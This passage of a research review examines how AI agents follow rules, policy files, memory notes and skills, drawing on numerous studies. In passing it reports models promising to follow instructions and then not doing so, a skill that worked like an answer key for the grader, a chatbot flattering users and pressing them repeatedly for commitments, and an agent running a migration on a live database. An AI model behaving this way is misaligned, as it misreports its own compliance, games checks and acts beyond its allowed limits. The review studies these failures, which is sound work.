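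These tests contain deliberate attempts to override a rule, but a policy file more often conflicts with the agent's ordinary task. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects whose rules required agents to reject certain contributions. All four models complied 0 percent of the time, even when the prompt contained the exact text of the rule. Perhaps a model that has learned to complete tasks gives too little weight to a rule that would stop it from completing one.

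### The wording of a rule

Tsuchida and colleagues tested whether the phrasing of a rule in a policy file changes how often an agent follows it. They took 86 programming tasks from 10 projects that already had such a file and added one rule as the last line of each file. The rule asked for the comment "# @tracked" directly under the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. They changed nothing else in the files, and a program could check whether the agent had followed the rule.

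They wrote the rule in four styles. The prescriptive version was a plain command. The explanatory version gave the same command and explained that an audit system uses the comment to find functions an agent has touched. The conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function", and the prohibitive version told the agent never to add or modify a function without the comment. Four pairings of harness and model each attempted every task three times in every style. A session counted as compliant only if every function concerned had the comment. The table gives compliance in percent.

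| Harness and model | Prescriptive | Explanatory | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Conditional wording did worse than both a plain command and a command with a reason in all three pairings where style made a significant difference. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an "if" makes the agent first judge whether its action meets the condition, which gives it an extra chance to overlook the rule.

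Giving a reason had a much less consistent effect. It made no difference to Opus 5, lowered Sonnet 5's compliance by 22 points, and tripled gpt-oss-120b's compliance from a very low start. So if team members use different agents with one shared file, no single style will be best for all of them. Opus 5, the stronger of the two Claude models, was much less sensitive to style. Its compliance differed by 14 points between the best and worst styles, compared with 54 points for Sonnet 5.

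Sonnet 5's 17.3 percent doesn't show that "never" is a bad way to start a rule, because the prohibitive sentence in the experiment used a double negative to require an action. The experiment didn't test a rule that forbids an action, such as "Never run a migration on the live database." Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which prohibitions were among the most robust requirements when a model had to handle a second task at the same time. Tsuchida and colleagues also used only one sentence per style, so any gap between styles may come from the particular sentence rather than the style. The two open models ran only on qwen-code, so it is unclear whether the model or the harness kept their compliance so low.

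### Rules about manner

A script can find a missing comment, but many of the rules that people care about most are harder to check, such as rules to be candid, to be cautious, or not to flatter the user. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) compared a deployed chatbot's behavior with its system prompt across 17,930 turns in 687 sessions. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, led young adults through four days of reflection on their careers. Two people labeled a sample of turns for moves such as praise, advice and challenge. Language models then labeled the whole set, after being tested for how closely they agreed with the two people.

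The research team had rewritten the prompt between two studies, so the audit covers one model under two sets of rules.

| Behavior | First prompt | What the chatbot did | Second prompt | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Avoid long responses | 24% of replies within two sentences | One or two sentences | 72% within two sentences |
| Advice | Offer suggestions | Advice in 20% of turns | No mention | Advice in 8% |
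| Praise | Don't overdo it | Praise in 84% of turns | Don't validate automatically | Praise in 52% |
| Challenge | No mention | Challenge in 1.1% of turns | Ask gently challenging questions | Challenge in 1.2% |
| Several questions at once | One question at a time | Several in 39% of turns | No such limit | Several in 42% |

Only one of the two prompts included the rule about challenge, but the chatbot behaved almost identically under both. More than half of the participants in the second study never received a challenge. The chatbot did give less praise under the firmer wording, though the participants were also different. The remaining praise looked automatic, because the chatbot praised about half of all answers whether the person was exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a few words.

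Nepal and colleagues conclude that every rule the chatbot followed could be checked from its output. Their data show that being checkable isn't enough for a rule to be followed. The chatbot ignored the limit of one question, even though questions are easy to count. The first prompt also required at least fifteen responses from the participant in each session, and only 7 percent of sessions reached that minimum.

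They suggest that the split arises because training and testing both reward what can be scored. The work on GPT-5-Mini fits this explanation, since Guo and colleagues left out any task that a Python program couldn't grade. Yet the models that McCauley and colleagues tested did best on rules about permitted topics and opinions, some of which can be assessed only by a judge that understands meaning. The comparison is loose, because those models are newer than GPT-4o and had to follow a rule for only one user request. Still, a rule about topics gives the model a boundary it can apply to the reply at hand, whereas "Don't be overly agreeable" leaves the model to decide how much agreement is too much. A model that praises by habit will probably set that limit high.

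A rule therefore has the best chance of fixing a behavior when it names a particular act and when to do it. Nepal and colleagues propose replacing the rule about agreeableness with a limit of one affirming clause per turn, and none in a turn that asks for a decision. They doubt that any wording of the rule about challenge would have worked with this model, and suggest using a second model only to raise one counterpoint per session. They haven't tested either change, but a team could at least see whether it was failing. In the database example, "be careful with migrations" has the same weakness as the rule about agreeableness. A better rule is "Before any migration, print the host name that the server reports and compare it with the list of live hosts", because it names an act and the team can check the transcript to see whether the agent did it.

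The transcript matters because an agent's agreement to a rule is poor evidence that it will follow the rule. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes sessions in which six models were told how to work through a set of files. In the 60 sessions without special framing, the models nearly always promised to follow the instruction but never did. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and complied in none.

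### A rule that worked too well

The same chatbot also closely followed a rule that may have harmed the people it was meant to help. The program was designed to help young adults explore careers and commit to a path, so each day's script told the chatbot to get the participant to settle on a goal, an obstacle and a strategy, or a set of steps. In a randomized trial, a comparison group answered almost the same questions in a written survey. In the larger study, the people who talked to the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their career plans, and slightly more doubtful, than the survey group.

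The transcripts suggest why. The survey asked for each decision once and accepted whatever the person wrote. The chatbot asked for a decision about ten times per participant. In 15.3 percent of the cases where people answered, they combined the options or admitted that they didn't know instead of choosing. The chatbot then almost always asked again. Just over half of these repeated requests produced a commitment, but these were the least certain commitments in the set, averaging 3.82 on a five-point scale of certainty, about half a point below other requested decisions.

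Participants who received more requests to decide reported more doubt at the end, even after Nepal and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial doubt (a standardized coefficient of 0.25). This doesn't prove that the requests caused the doubt, because the chatbot asked again when someone hesitated, so indecisive people received more requests. Of 32 such associations, this was also the only one that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the smaller first study found a weaker association that could be due to chance.

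If the explanation is right, obeying the rule more closely would have made things worse. The rule required people to state a choice as a sign of commitment, and the chatbot pursued the statement at the expense of the commitment. An audit that checked only compliance would have found nothing wrong with the rule. Nepal and colleagues found the problem only because the trial also measured how people felt about their plans afterwards. To fix it, they propose another checkable rule, under which the chatbot asks for each decision once and accepts "I'm not sure" as an answer.

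### Turning review comments into rules

Comments from people who review an agent's work can be a steady source of rules. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe one such system, which they used at Microsoft on a platform of more than 35 connected services. The agent writes code and goes through a checklist before submitting it, and a human reviewer then comments on it. If the team accepts a comment and an engineer judges that the mistake could plausibly recur elsewhere, the engineer writes a rule into a shared instruction file, which every later session loads. Each rule has a scope, a reason and a link to the comment behind it, and changes to the file go through the same review as changes to the code.

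Over four weeks the file grew from 5 behavioral rules to 18, along with more than 15 coding standards and a 15-item checklist. After the team had written a rule against each of nine kinds of error, Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty counted no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures".

That number is weaker evidence for the rules than it looks. There were only 11 sessions, and every session after a rule was written counts as an exposure for its error, whether or not the agent had an opportunity to make that error. An error with a rule from the first session therefore gets ten exposures. Only four of the sessions mainly involved writing new code, while others went to reviewing code or investigating incidents. The two engineers acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent with one that lacked the rules, so nobody knows how often these errors would have come back anyway. The result is compatible with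 the rules working very well, but also with most of them rarely being tested.

Of the 18 behavioral rules, 7 came from human reviewers, fewer than the description of the method suggests. Another 4 came from automated review tools, 3 from failures in the running system, and 4 from what the paper calls self-discovery.

The design depends heavily on the reviewers being right and on the rules having the right scope. An early rule required the agent to dispose of every object of a certain type after using it. Disposing of web clients that the framework creates and manages is a mistake, and a later rule forbade it. The two rules contradicted each other until someone noticed during a code review and narrowed the first.

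Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty make it a principle that the team adds and refines rules but rarely removes any. Their file and a developer's personal rules together came to about 4,800 words after a month, which fits easily into a model's context. It is less clear whether the model could still follow every rule after a few years of additions.

### What happens as rules pile up

Measurements of how well models follow many instructions at once depend on what counts as success. In IFScale, a 2025 test that Kutomanov summarizes, a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 given words. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68 percent, and most of the errors were omissions. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined up to twenty instructions of different kinds, such as a word limit, a required heading and a ban on question marks. With one instruction,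 all three models tested complied about 96 percent of the time. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60 percent of the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43 percent and GPT-5-mini 20 percent.

A stricter measure counts only replies that keep every rule. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Claude Sonnet 5 kept every rule 94 percent of the time with 10 rules, 75 percent with 20 and 24 percent with 40. At 80 rules, the rate was practically zero for all five models. A model can score near zero on this measure and still keep most of the rules. If it kept each rule with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, it would satisfy all 80 less than 2 percent of the time (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017). The strict measure is therefore misleading when most of the rules concern style, but it is appropriate when a single broken rule is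 a disaster.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension between instructions is an important reason why compliance falls as their number grows. In one of Anand and Chattaraj's examples, GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction to answer in JSON, a strict data format, and thereby broke four others, including those asking for a heading and lowercase text. The model gave no warning. Having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the list once, to group related rules and state which has priority in a conflict, raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11 points on longer lists but had no reliable effect on Sonnet 4.6's own compliance.

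Kutomanov eliminated such conflicts by using rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could apply about 37 of them with 95 percent accuracy. So there is still a limit even when the rules are simple and never conflict.

In all these tests, most or all of the rules apply to the same reply. Policy files differ because they include rules that are irrelevant on most days, such as one about database migrations. In *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026) took 3,200 items from real policy files and had a model rewrite most of them as checkable instructions about wording. Most of these instructions applied to only one format, such as email. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed 91 percent of the relevant instructions when it had 40 items in its context, but only 5 percent of those same instructions when it had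 all 3,200. The total number of relevant instructions it followed per task also fell, from about 24 with 200 items loaded to 4 with all 3,200.

Few real files come near 3,200 items. Liu and colleagues report that McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no drop in coding agents' compliance as files grew within a realistic range. A team with thirty rules probably doesn't need to worry about the number alone, but a harness that turns every past session into new rules could eventually accumulate enough to reduce compliance.

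Liu and colleagues also work out how large a file should be. They write the value of a file *S* per session as

*R*(*S*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *q*ᵢ(*S*) − *κC*(*S*)

Here *w*ᵢ is what rule *i* would be worth per session if the agent always followed it when relevant, *q*ᵢ(*S*) is the chance that the agent follows it given everything else in the file, *C*(*S*) is the file's length in tokens, and *κ* is the cost of a token. If the agent can follow only a limited number of rules per session on average, however many it reads, the file's benefit has a ceiling while its cost keeps growing. For example, if the best rule is worth the cost of 10,000 tokens and the agent can follow three rules per session, no file longer than 30,000 tokens is worth loading. A team that tests each rule alone and adds every one that helps will eventually exceed that limit.

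Deciding which rules to remove is hard because how often an agent follows a rule doesn't show how much the rule matters. The agent may often ignore the rule about host names, which protects the database, and always follow one about comment style. A policy of deleting ignored rules would then remove the one that protects the database. A rule that isn't in the file is harder still to judge, because the transcripts show its absence only when something goes wrong.

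Liu and colleagues calculate how many times a reviewer should see the same gap before adding a rule. The answer is two for a certain range of harms from gaps and unnecessary rules, which matches Anthropic's advice to add a rule when Claude repeats a mistake. The answer falls to one if another occurrence would do more harm than the unnecessary rules that waiting would prevent.

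## Author, evidence, wording and placement as separate causes

The note about the orders table and the rule against migrations on the live database differ in more than who wrote them. The note describes the accident and sits in the agent's memory folder, while the rule is a command in a policy file. If the agent repeats the accident when given the note but not when given the rule, any of these differences could be the reason.

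Four features of a lesson or rule can each affect an agent's behavior, so they need to be considered separately. The author is whoever wrote it. The evidence is what it is based on, such as a failed session, years of work on a project, or whatever a model learned in training. The wording may describe what happened or tell the agent what to do (directive wording). The placement is where the text enters the context, which affects when the model reads it and how much authority it has.

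Let *y*(*a*, *e*, *w*, *p*) be the probability that the agent acts correctly in a later session, given the author, evidence, wording and placement of the lesson. The effect of authorship is then

*y*(agent, *e*, *w*, *p*) − *y*(person, *e*, *w*, *p*)

with the same evidence, wording and placement on both sides. Comparing the note with the rule changes the wording and placement too, so it can't measure this difference.

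A model's behavior depends only on its weights and context, so the same model given identical contexts will behave the same way, apart from chance, no matter who wrote them. Authorship can still matter indirectly, because an author who knows more can write a better text, and because the context may contain signs of who wrote it, such as a file name, a role label or a familiar style.

### Texts that are neither purely self-written nor purely imposed

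Many real lessons don't fit the division between self-written and imposed, but each can still be described by the four causes.

| Text | Author of the words | Evidence | Wording | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's note about the orders table | The agent | Its own failed session | Description | Memory folder |
| The rule against migrations on the live database | The developer | The same accident, seen afterwards | Command | Policy file |
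| A developer's correction that the agent paraphrases and saves | The agent | The developer's knowledge | Either | Memory folder |
| A policy file that a model drafts and a person approves | The model | A reading of the code | Usually both | Policy file |
| A rule that a second model compiles from a user's complaints | The second model | The user's corrections | Command | Wherever the harness puts it |

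When an agent paraphrases a developer's correction, the result counts as self-written in a test of whether agents follow their own words, but not in a test of whether they can work out what they did wrong. Paraphrasing can also change the content. If a developer says "check the host name before migrations on customer data", the agent may save "check the host name before migrations", or only "be careful with customer data".

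Approving a model's draft is different from writing it, because approval gives the draft the standing of an imposed rule without changing its words. Approval adds evidence only if the person knows something that the model didn't and uses it to correct the draft. For example, someone who knows that TEST_DB_URL is misleading might add a warning.

Placement also affects who decides whether the text loads. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) proposes choosing between skills, memory files, hooks and other mechanisms by asking who decides whether each one runs and what it guarantees. The same sentence could therefore work in a policy file and fail in a skill that the agent never opens.

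### Skills written before the agent has tried anything

People often take *SkillsBench* as evidence that agents can't write good instructions for themselves. It measures how much skills help with professional tasks, such as analyzing financial filings or finding places at risk of flooding. The first version (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks, five times each. The agents worked without skills, with skills curated by people, or with skills they had written themselves. A fixed program checked whether each attempt passed.

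The curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3 to 40.6 percent, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. Self-generated skills lowered it by 1.3 points on the five combinations that could run this condition. The change ranged from a loss of 5.6 points for GPT-5.2 to a gain of 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

A prompt told the agent to write the self-generated skills before it began the task, so it had no earlier attempt, failed or successful, to learn from. Li and colleagues say that this condition isolates what the model already knows about the field. An agent that wouldn't think of the right method while solving a task is unlikely to think of it a few minutes earlier. The result therefore provides little evidence about lessons an agent writes after a mistake it has recognized, such as running a migration on the wrong database.

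The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the curated skills either. Contributors had to write the task instructions themselves, but they could take skills from public repositories or from their own professional experience. The selection also favored curated skills. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in the latest version of *SkillsBench* that they chose skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. The 16-point gain therefore shows how much good skills help on tasks chosen because skills help with them.

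In the latest version, which covers newer models, curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. This is close to the earlier gain, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that only 79 of the 87 tasks were in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 had changed.

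Li and colleagues tested self-generated skills on three of the combinations. The table gives pass rates in percent.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Stronger models did worse with skills they had written themselves than the older models had, but the procedure was also different. This time, one session read the task, inspected its files as needed and wrote the skills, but was told not to solve the task. A fresh session then tried to solve it. As before, the session writing the skills had no record of an attempt to learn from.

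An audit of twelve attempts, chosen because the conditions gave very different results, found several separate problems. In ten of them the solving agent never opened the skills, which is a failure of placement. In another case the writing session had already produced a correct file, but it obeyed the order not to solve the task, and the attempt ended before a solving agent delivered anything. One skill that an agent did use wrongly insisted that a 3D scan was in millimeters, and the agent submitted a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. (The maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimeter reading as well.)

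The clearest success for a self-generated skill was misleading because the skill was closer to an answer key than to a lesson. The agent that wrote it had worked inside the graded environment, and the skill listed the same page elements that the checker inspected.

These cases don't fully explain the drop. Unread skills can't mislead an agent, so they should leave it at about its usual pass rate, not 11 points below. Missing runs could account for at most about three points. The size of the drop on Claude Code is also uncertain. A pass rate of 43 percent over 261 runs has a margin of about 6 points either way, by the interval formula that Li and colleagues use, 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

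### Policy files by models and by developers

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, holds placement more constant. It compared coding agents with no policy file, a file drafted by a model, and a file committed by the project's developers. Each harness loaded both kinds of file in the same way.

The study covered four pairings of harness and model, the strongest of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the tasks, 300 came from popular Python projects without developer-written files, and 138 came from 12 less well-known projects that had them. An agent succeeded if its code change passed all the tests.

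| Comparison | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written file against none, popular projects | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Model-written file against none, less well-known projects | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developer-written file against none, less well-known projects | +2.4 points | 0.21 | up to +19% |
| Developer-written against model-written file | about +4.4 points | 0.038 | |

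Neither the developers' files nor the models' clearly changed the success rate compared with having no file. The developers' files did better than the models', but that result is fragile because a common correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the files made no real difference.

Published summaries of the study disagree because the paper changed. An earlier abstract of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* concluded that policy files tend to lower success rates, whereas the latest version finds no general improvement. Its introduction also puts the developers' advantage over models at 7 percent, while its results imply about 4.4 percentage points. The 7 percent may be relative to the success rate, but the paper doesn't explain it.

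The agents followed the files, but as with the career chatbot, following instructions didn't guarantee a better result. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which raised the cost. GPT-5.2 spent 22 percent more reasoning tokens on the popular projects when it had a model-written file. Most of the model-written files contained overviews of the code, but these didn't help the agents find the relevant files sooner.

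The files differed in the evidence behind them as well as in who wrote them. A model drafted its file by reading the project before the agent attempted any task. Developers usually know which commands break and which conventions newcomers miss, and they may have added rules after earlier mistakes. Some may also have edited a model's draft. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the committed files differed significantly from model-written ones. This makes it likely that people wrote or edited them, but it doesn't identify who wrote each line. The advantage of about 4 points, if it is real, could come from what the developers knew.

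In this study, files written by stronger models didn't reliably help. When GPT-5.1 Mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder used files by GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 instead of their own, success rose by 2 percent on the popular projects and fell by 3 percent on the others. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the study, and they might write better files.

### Changing the author or the evidence alone

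*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested lessons from experience, which neither of those studies did, and its design comes closer to separating the author's effect from the evidence's effect. A model first attempted half of the tasks in a field, such as editing spreadsheets or fixing software. Either the same model or a second one then read the records of those attempts and wrote a skill. The harness put the skill in the first model's system prompt, and that model attempted the other half.

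Six models used the skills and five wrote them, in five fields. The skills raised scores in 75 percent of the 150 combinations of user, writer and field. SkillsBench found a weaker result for self-generated skills. The evidence behind the skills is one plausible reason for the difference, although the tasks and models also differed.

Five models both wrote and used skills, so their results show whether a model gains more from a skill it wrote itself. The published figures average to a gain of about 2.4 points from a model's own skills and about 2.6 points from another model's. Each model counts equally as writer and as user in both averages, so an especially good writer can't have distorted the comparison. Every skill was based on the attempts of the model that used it, and all were placed in the same location.

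These figures give no sign that models benefit more from their own words. They can't rule out a small effect, since only 25 of the combinations paired a model with its own skill and the individual results ranged from a loss of more than 4 points to a gain of more than 8. All the writers were models, so the comparison doesn't show whether a person's words would have a different effect.

Changing the evidence behind a skill visibly changed its effect. Huang and colleagues compared two spreadsheet skills with the same author, GPT-5.4-mini, and the same placement. One drew on attempts by GPT-5.4, the strongest model at these tasks without a skill, and the other on attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest. All six models improved with the first skill, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. With the second, some got worse, including GPT-5.4, which lost 2 points. This is only one pair of skills.

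In a separate test on three fields, skills based only on failures did worst in all three, which agrees with Anthropic's result for notes that recorded only failures. The best mix of successes and failures varied by field. More successes helped on spreadsheets, while more failures helped in AlfWorld, where failed attempts show which actions the simulated household doesn't allow.

Huang and colleagues rewrote skills as numbered lists, bulleted lists, checklists and prose, and found that layout made no significant difference for any of the six models. Changing the writer, and with it the content, made a significant difference for five of them. The layout test didn't compare commands with descriptions, since a command can appear in a list or in a paragraph.

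The study also shows why having a reviewer approve a model's draft may add little. GPT-5.4, standing in for a human reviewer, read 151 pairs of skills and predicted which skill in each pair would work better. It was right 46.4 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would be. When the two skills' results differed by at least 5 points, it usually picked the worse one and was right only 15.8 percent of the time.

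Accuracy rose to 73.8 percent when the reviewer looked for three features: an explanation of how a failure happens, specific actions, and a list of risky actions to avoid. Huang and colleagues had derived these criteria from the same results, so that figure is probably too high. Giving the criteria to the writer was a better test, and it improved skills in all nine combinations they tried, by 1.55 points on average. A list of general qualities, such as clarity and completeness, lowered scores by 0.59 points.

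### Turning corrections into commands

The evidence for directive wording comes mainly from *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026), which uses a set of 71 scenarios called DC-Bench to test whether agents apply earlier corrections. The agent works as a financial analyst or in customer support. It first does a task about one company, and either a person corrects it or its own tool calls reveal a mistake. In a new session, the agent is asked about a different company, and the harness supplies whatever the memory system being tested has kept. The tools return prepared results, so every memory system is tested in the same situation.

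GPT-4 graded each answer against three to eight weighted requirements. A program also checked details such as how many tools the agent had called, and failing this check reduced the score to zero. Each score is the average over five runs. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in the main test.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor built five memory systems, each more elaborate than the one before.

| System | What it adds | Form of the lessons | Compliance |
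|---|---|---|---|
| doc_naive | Splits past sessions into pieces and retrieves similar ones | Raw excerpts | 55% |
| doc_chunk | Labels the pieces and detects which messages are corrections | Shorter excerpts | 63% |
| hybrid_raw | Links corrections to people, subjects and tool results, and searches again after tool calls | Corrections in their original words | 70% |
| lucid_dc | Has Claude Sonnet 4 look for repeated mistakes in the agent's tool calls | Original corrections, plus commands about tool use | 82% |
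| forge_dc | Has Sonnet 4 turn human corrections into commands too, and supplies them when they apply | Commands | 95% |

With no memory, the agent scored 10 percent. Two memory products designed mainly for facts, mem0 and Zep, scored 12 and 15 percent. Two systems that extract procedures from past work, AWM and Memp, scored 34 and 49 percent. On five other models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5, forge_dc scored between 93 and 97 percent. It added 159 tokens to the context on average, compared with 1,651 for hybrid_raw.

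lucid_dc gave the agent both commands about tool use, drawn from its own failures, and human corrections in their original words. The agent reliably followed the commands but often ignored the corrections. When forge_dc rewrote the corrections as commands, the agent followed those too. Wording is therefore a better explanation for the difference than the source of the lesson.

But placement also changed. lucid_dc put its commands under a heading that labeled them mandatory, while the corrections were presented as past evidence. forge_dc delivers general rules before the task, in an invented exchange between the user and the assistant. Other rules enter the system prompt between tool calls, when the relevant data appears. In the database example, a rule about host names could load just after the agent reads TEST_DB_URL and is about to make the mistake.

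Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that their stages are cumulative and don't isolate the effect of any one part. The last stage alone added compiled corrections, a way to resolve conflicts between people, triggers for individual rules, and new placements. Together these raised the score by 13 points, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

The 12-point gain from hybrid_raw to lucid_dc probably came mainly from added evidence rather than wording. Ten of the 71 scenarios required the agent to learn from mistakes in its tool calls that no person had corrected. hybrid_raw had never extracted lessons from these mistakes. With lucid_dc, the score on those ten scenarios rose from 0 to 78 percent, which accounts for about 11 of the 12 points (10 × 78 / 71 ≈ 11). The experiment didn't test the same lessons worded as descriptions.

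Another test makes simple loss of the correction a less likely explanation. Vahdat and Vaezipoor left the whole original conversation in the agent's context for 54 scenarios, and the agent scored 69 percent. Adding forge_dc's commands raised this to 90 percent, so the agent hadn't made full use of a conversation it could read. The difference was largest for mistakes in tool calls.

They also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each rule. This was closer to a controlled comparison because the rest of the system stayed the same. Compliance was flat or slightly lower on every model tested. They attribute this to the model evaluating the rule, and sometimes overriding it, when it is given a reason. Results were less uniform in the policy-wording experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues, where a reason helped one weak model and hurt Claude Sonnet 5.

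The reason for a rule may be worth storing even if it doesn't raise compliance. DC-Bench mostly scores agents on whether they apply a correction, but people who later review the rule need to know why it exists. They can store the reason with the rule and leave the reason out of the agent's context.

The benchmark is also limited because the same team designed the scenarios, the grading and the five systems, and adapted AWM and Memp for the comparison. Despite the score of 95 percent on 71 scenarios, neither forge_dc nor any of its predecessors passed a scenario about skipping a step under certain conditions or one about repeated escalation of a support case. Overall, the results are good evidence for giving an agent short commands at the right moment, but weaker evidence for directive wording on its own.

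### Does a model heed its own words more?

There is a more ambitious argument for self-written lessons, which can be called the argument from ownership. Even with the same evidence, the same placement and equally good wording, it holds that a lesson will work better if the agent wrote it. People often keep resolutions that they made themselves more faithfully than orders from others, and models learned from human writing. The argument needs four premises:

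1. The model can recognize, from the text or from something around it, that the lesson is its own.
2. It gives more weight to text that it takes to be its own.
3. The extra weight affects what it does, not only the opinions it expresses.
4. All of this remains true in a new session.

Studies of self-preference bear on the second premise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes work in which Banaji, a psychologist, and her colleagues Steven Lehr and Mary Cipperman found what they call "self-love" in GPT, Gemini and Claude. But a model that favors itself in its answers may not follow its own notes more faithfully.

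The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In the classic human version, people who write an essay against their own view often shift toward the essay's position, especially if they believe they chose to write it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*.

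The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral essay about the normal distribution. It then answered four questions about Putin, with instructions to ignore the earlier task and use its broad knowledge. In the first study, of 150 conversations, its ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay it had written.

A model's answers tend to follow the tone of whatever is already in its context, so this shift alone doesn't show that authorship matters. In a second study of 900 conversations, Lehr and colleagues therefore either ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose freely but hinted at which essay would be more useful. The table gives the shift in standard deviations, compared with the neutral essay.

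| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Against Putin | 1.37 | 1.83 |

The apparent choice increased the effect. To check whether GPT-4o had just written better essays when it could choose, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result. They concluded that GPT-4o shows something that functions like a human sense of self, but did not claim that it is conscious.

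Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that any text in the context can influence the answers, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first study three times. In some conversations the model wrote the essay, and in others the user's message included it. The ratings shifted toward the essay in every condition. The same happened when they supplied the entire conversation as one block of text and only labeled the essay as the model's or the user's.

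Their result shows that authorship isn't necessary for the shift, but authorship could still make the shift larger. They repeated only the first study, so they didn't test the effect of choice, which is the main evidence for Lehr and colleagues' interpretation. Cummins and colleagues point out that small changes in a prompt often alter a model's output in surprising ways, and replacing an order with an invitation may be one such change. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues rejected the charge that they had treated the model as human and said that new data invalidated the criticism.

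Neither side's experiment supports the third or fourth premise. GPT-4o gave opinions about a politician moments after the essay, in the same conversation. It didn't have to change a plan, give up a shortcut or do extra work, which an agent must do when it stops to check a host name.

A more basic objection to the fourth premise is that an agent in a new session doesn't remember writing the note. It has only the words in a file, whereas a person who keeps a resolution remembers making it, or at least recognizes the handwriting.

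A defender of the argument can reply that the words may be enough. The harness may label the folder as the agent's own memories, or the note may contain the words "I did not check". A model may also apply text in its own style more easily, because it would produce similar text itself.

But a developer can imitate all of these signs. Someone else can write in the first person, save the file in the memory folder, or have the model rephrase a rule in its usual style. forge_dc already places rules in an invented exchange. If ownership works through such signs, imposed rules can have the same benefits. Conversely, if a company moves an agent to a newer model, that model reads its predecessor's notes as its own.

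Huang and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence on style, because their models carried out tasks instead of giving opinions and read skills they had not written in the same session. A model's own skills had no advantage in these tests. A model's own notes may even be at a disadvantage, because tool output has low priority. The argument from ownership could still be right, but these studies give developers no reason to rely on it.

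### An experiment that would isolate authorship

A suitable experiment would keep the content and placement of a lesson the same and vary only its author and wording. That gives four arms, or groups of trials:

| | Command | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's words | The agent writes "Compare the host name with the list of live hosts before any migration." | The agent writes that the migration hit the live database because it hadn't compared the host name with the list of live hosts. |
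| Another author's words | A person writes a command with the same content. | A person writes a description with the same content. |

The experiment could run as follows:

1. An agent makes a mistake, and the harness saves the full record of the session.
2. The agent and a person each work from that record and write a command and a description.
3. Reviewers who don't know the authors check that all four texts give the same cause, the same situation and the same remedy, at about the same length.
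4. The harness puts one of the texts in the same place in a new session, without naming its author.
5. The agent faces a similar situation, and a program records whether it takes the correct action.

The third step matters most. If the person knows a better remedy than the agent does and that remedy stays in the text, the experiment measures knowledge again. The descriptions also need to contain the remedy, or the commands would do better because of the extra information.

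The required number of trials depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the agent acts correctly in 80 percent of trials in one arm and 70 percent in another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at a two-sided 5 percent significance level, the number of trials in each arm must be about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

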